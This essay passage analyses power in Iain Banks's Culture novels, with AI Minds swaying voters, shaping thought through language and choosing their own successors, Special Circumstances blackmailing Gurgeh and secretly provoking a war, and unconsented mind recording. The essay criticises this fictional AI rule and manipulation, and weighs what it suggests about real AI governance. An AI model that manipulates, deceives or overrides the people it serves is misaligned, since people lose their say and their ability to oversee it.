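Heath calls the Culture's government a "benevolent technocracy" of AIs that makes all the important decisions, and Jacobs thinks these AIs, called Minds, hold all the power. This is consistent with the Culture holding votes, because a Mind usually carries out the decisions and, on an Orbital of 50 billion people, can talk to every voter at once. If it persuaded one voter in fifty to switch sides, it would move a billion votes without breaking any rule. Banks admits that voters have less say aboard ships, where he puts the status of humans somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites, though he says even the most arrogant Minds "at least pretend to listen".

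Minds also influence what people want. They designed the Culture's language, Marain, and Banks told Roberts that it encourages people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a visitor from the Culture starts to behave differently after speaking a foreign language for a long time. Jacobs describes Marain as powerful training in the correct ideology. People raised this way might vote freely but rarely for anything the Minds disliked.

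The freedom to leave is also unequal. The Peace faction kept the Culture's technology because its Minds left with it. A person who leaves alone to join another civilisation loses access to that technology, and Contact, the Culture's organisation for dealing with other civilisations, supervises the move. In practice, people who leave can keep their way of life only if some Minds agree to go with them.

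The Minds are also ageless. AIs have designed almost all of the Culture's new AIs, so the group that runs the society picks its own new members, as the Soviet leadership did. New generations of humans replace old ones, but this never removes a Mind from power.

*A Political History of the Future* (2018) rightly describes the Culture as being as free as any society we can imagine, yet governed by AIs. I think the Minds are a ruling class but not a single ruling group. They are too numerous and quarrelsome to resemble the board of a company with a monopoly on emulation, so a human who falls out with one Mind can find another. But humans have no power to defend their great freedom against the Minds, so they could do nothing if most Minds decided to stop holding votes.

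### Contact and Special Circumstances

Contact is the closest thing the Culture has to a conventional technocratic elite. It is small, but Banks calls it the most coherent part of the Culture and "almost a civilisation within a civilisation". Its secret section, Special Circumstances, carries out the interventions that would embarrass the rest of the Culture.

The Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances, is willing to manipulate the Culture's own citizens as well as foreigners. In *The Player of Games*, it wants to bring down Azad, a cruel empire that chooses its emperor through a vast board game, and it needs Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best players, to help. A drone tempts Gurgeh to cheat in a match at home and then blackmails him into accepting the mission, and nobody tells him its real purpose.

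Some Minds in *Excession* go further. They secretly tempt a sadistic species called the Affront into stealing stored Culture warships, so that the Culture will have an excuse for war. A few other Minds suspect the plot, but the public gets no vote on it. Benevolence motivates the conspirators, who want to end the Affront's sadism and protect its victims.

The Culture made a worse mistake with the Chelgrians. Contact secretly helped reformers who wanted to end the Chelgrians' strict caste system, and the civil war that followed killed billions. The Culture then admitted what it had done. Jacobs wonders why such powerful intelligences didn't foresee the disaster. He suggests that they can manage people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at predicting anyone else.

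Banks told Roberts that the Culture has to prove statistically that its interventions generally do good, and that the Chelgrian war changed those statistics and made later interventions more cautious. Counting failures this way is better than hiding them, but past averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose each intervention has a 99 percent chance of saving ten million lives and a 1 percent chance of killing five billion people. The policy would be expected to kill far more people than it saves, yet there is a 37 percent chance that the first hundred interventions will include no disaster and the record will look perfect.

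Heath thinks Contact explains both how the Culture lasts and how it spreads. In a society where nobody needs to work, helping less fortunate civilisations gives people a sense of purpose. It also makes those civilisations more like the Culture, so he compares Contact to a reproductive system. He thinks the Culture is more like the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb every society they meet, than it looks. Banks had already denied this, saying Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature Cultures. Heath's view still seems to fit the novels better, since Contact consistently supports whichever side shares the Culture's values.

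If Heath is right, the Culture's success could become a problem, because it would eventually have nobody left to help. Jacobs concludes more bluntly that a utopia requires enemies. An elite might likewise keep a foreign mission or threat going because it unites people at home.

In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) raise the political objection that Special Circumstances justifies authoritarianism by presenting it as an exception, and they connect this to the novels' popularity with technology billionaires such as Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. Banks did not intend this. He told Roberts that he despised American libertarianism and called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". His characters also voice this objection. In *Use of Weapons* (1990), when a Special Circumstances agent explains that the usual rules of right and wrong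 don't apply to her work, a recruit replies that this might sound like an excuse for bad behaviour, and she agrees that it might be one. A real agency could still quote her explanation and leave out the recruit's reply.

### Uploading under coercion: *Surface Detail*

*Surface Detail* (2010) describes civilisations that control people by uploading the minds of the dead and torturing some of them in artificial hells. One species, the Pavuleans, uses the threat of hell to keep the living obedient. Two Pavulean academics, Prin and Chay, secretly enter their hell to expose it. Prin escapes and testifies to the Pavulean parliament, but has to leave Chay behind.

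A ruler can normally threaten a rebel with nothing worse than a painful death, which may not deter someone who is ready to die. Hell is a worse threat because the punishment starts after death and need never end, so it could deter even an emulation that accepts deletion. But the ruler needs a recording of the rebel's mind, so a movement that expected this punishment would try to avoid being scanned or to destroy its members' saved states.

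Hells also avoid part of Hanson's objection that a virtual world full of unproductive people would waste money. Prisoners in hell produce nothing, but fear of it might keep millions of others at work. If an emulation cost $30 an hour to run, one prisoner would cost about $260,000 a year, and a government might need only a few prisoners if the public believed there were many. The government would have to reveal enough to frighten people but not so much that they revolted, and Prin's testimony is dangerous because it gives them the details.

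The civilisations that disagree about hells are fighting a war inside a simulation to decide whether to keep them. The Culture opposes the hells but has stayed out of the war and promised to accept the result. When the opponents of the hells start losing, they try to hack the simulation and then take the war into the real world. By then, a businessman named Joiler Veppers has collected about 70 percent of the hells on computers at his country estate. He wants to escape his contracts to run them, so he secretly arranges an attack on his own property. Culture agents make sure it succeeds while pretending to try to stop it.

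Most of the hells disappear because one contractor no longer wants them. The governments that relied on them had left the work of running the machines to an outsider, who then had the power to end the threat. The Culture breaks the spirit of its promise, but for a purpose that most readers will support.

The same technology also saves Lededje Y'breq, a woman whom Veppers has enslaved and then murders. A device in her brain transmits her mind to a Culture ship, which gives her a new body. Another Culture ship had implanted the device ten years earlier without telling her. She is glad to be alive, but the Culture recorded her mind without asking, as the rulers of the hells do with their victims, though it used the recording to revive her rather than to punish her.

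### The Culture and the Peace Authority

Vinge's Peace Authority lasts about two generations, far less than the Culture. Each novelist chose how his society would fare, but comparing the societies shows how differently two powerful technical elites might operate.

| | Peace Authority | The Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology? | One organisation, which bans rival research | Every large ship and Orbital, though Minds run it |
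| What is secret? | How to make the weapon | What Special Circumstances is doing |
| Can people leave? | No, because its bans cover the world | Yes, but those who leave alone lose the technology |
| How do errors get corrected? | Rebels overthrow the government | Votes, arguments among Minds, and revised statistics |

The Authority's power comes from its secret, so it loses both when rebels build a better generator. The Culture could publish the plans of all its ships and its government would go on as before. Exposing a secret operation would cause a scandal, perhaps a war, but it wouldn't give anyone the means to replace the Minds.

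Secrecy also helps explain why the Authority misunderstands its own weapon for fifty years. In the Culture, by contrast, a huge number of Minds have the same scientific knowledge and can check one another's work. They make their worst errors about foreign societies, which they know less well.

The contrast is weaker from a foreigner's point of view. The Chelgrians had no vote on Contact's plans for them, didn't know about the plans, and could never have matched the Culture's weapons. To them, the Culture was a secretive group of experts who thought they were preventing suffering. The Authority's leader thinks the same of himself. The Chelgrians couldn't opt out of the Culture's influence, and the lessons of their war helped whichever civilisation Contact dealt with next.

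### What Banks leaves unexplained

Life in the Culture is good only as long as the Minds remain kind. Banks gives some reasons why they might. Their designers make them want to live, learn and enjoy their own thoughts, and he argues that such beings would find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of themselves. But a Mind could find that boring and still enjoy ruling people, and wanting to understand the universe doesn't imply caring about the humans in it.

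The Culture offers AIs that turn out badly a redesign, a smaller role or a restricted exile. This works for individual Minds that differ from the rest, but the standard is whatever most Minds currently think. If they all slowly came to care less about humans, each new Mind would seem normal to the ones that designed it, and humans might be the only ones to object. Jacobs reports that Banks replied "If we're lucky" when an interviewer asked whether gods would really be like the Minds.

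Banks also assumes an unusually pleasant population and limitless energy, which the Culture's ships draw from a grid between universes. He told Roberts that real humans might be too stupid and aggressive to build anything similar unless they changed their genes. If so, a group trying to create a Culture would first have to decide which human traits to remove, and would have great power over everyone else while doing so.

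Banks also did not write the story of how the Culture began. His essay calls this its most vulnerable period, when the old governments and companies might still have defeated the rebellious habitats. When Roberts asked him how much conflict there had been in the Culture's history, he answered, "A lot, probably. I've never worked it out." An elite with the first few emulations would be in the same kind of period. Its computers would be few and expensive, its subjects would have nowhere to go, and nobody would yet know whether the minds in charge could be trusted.
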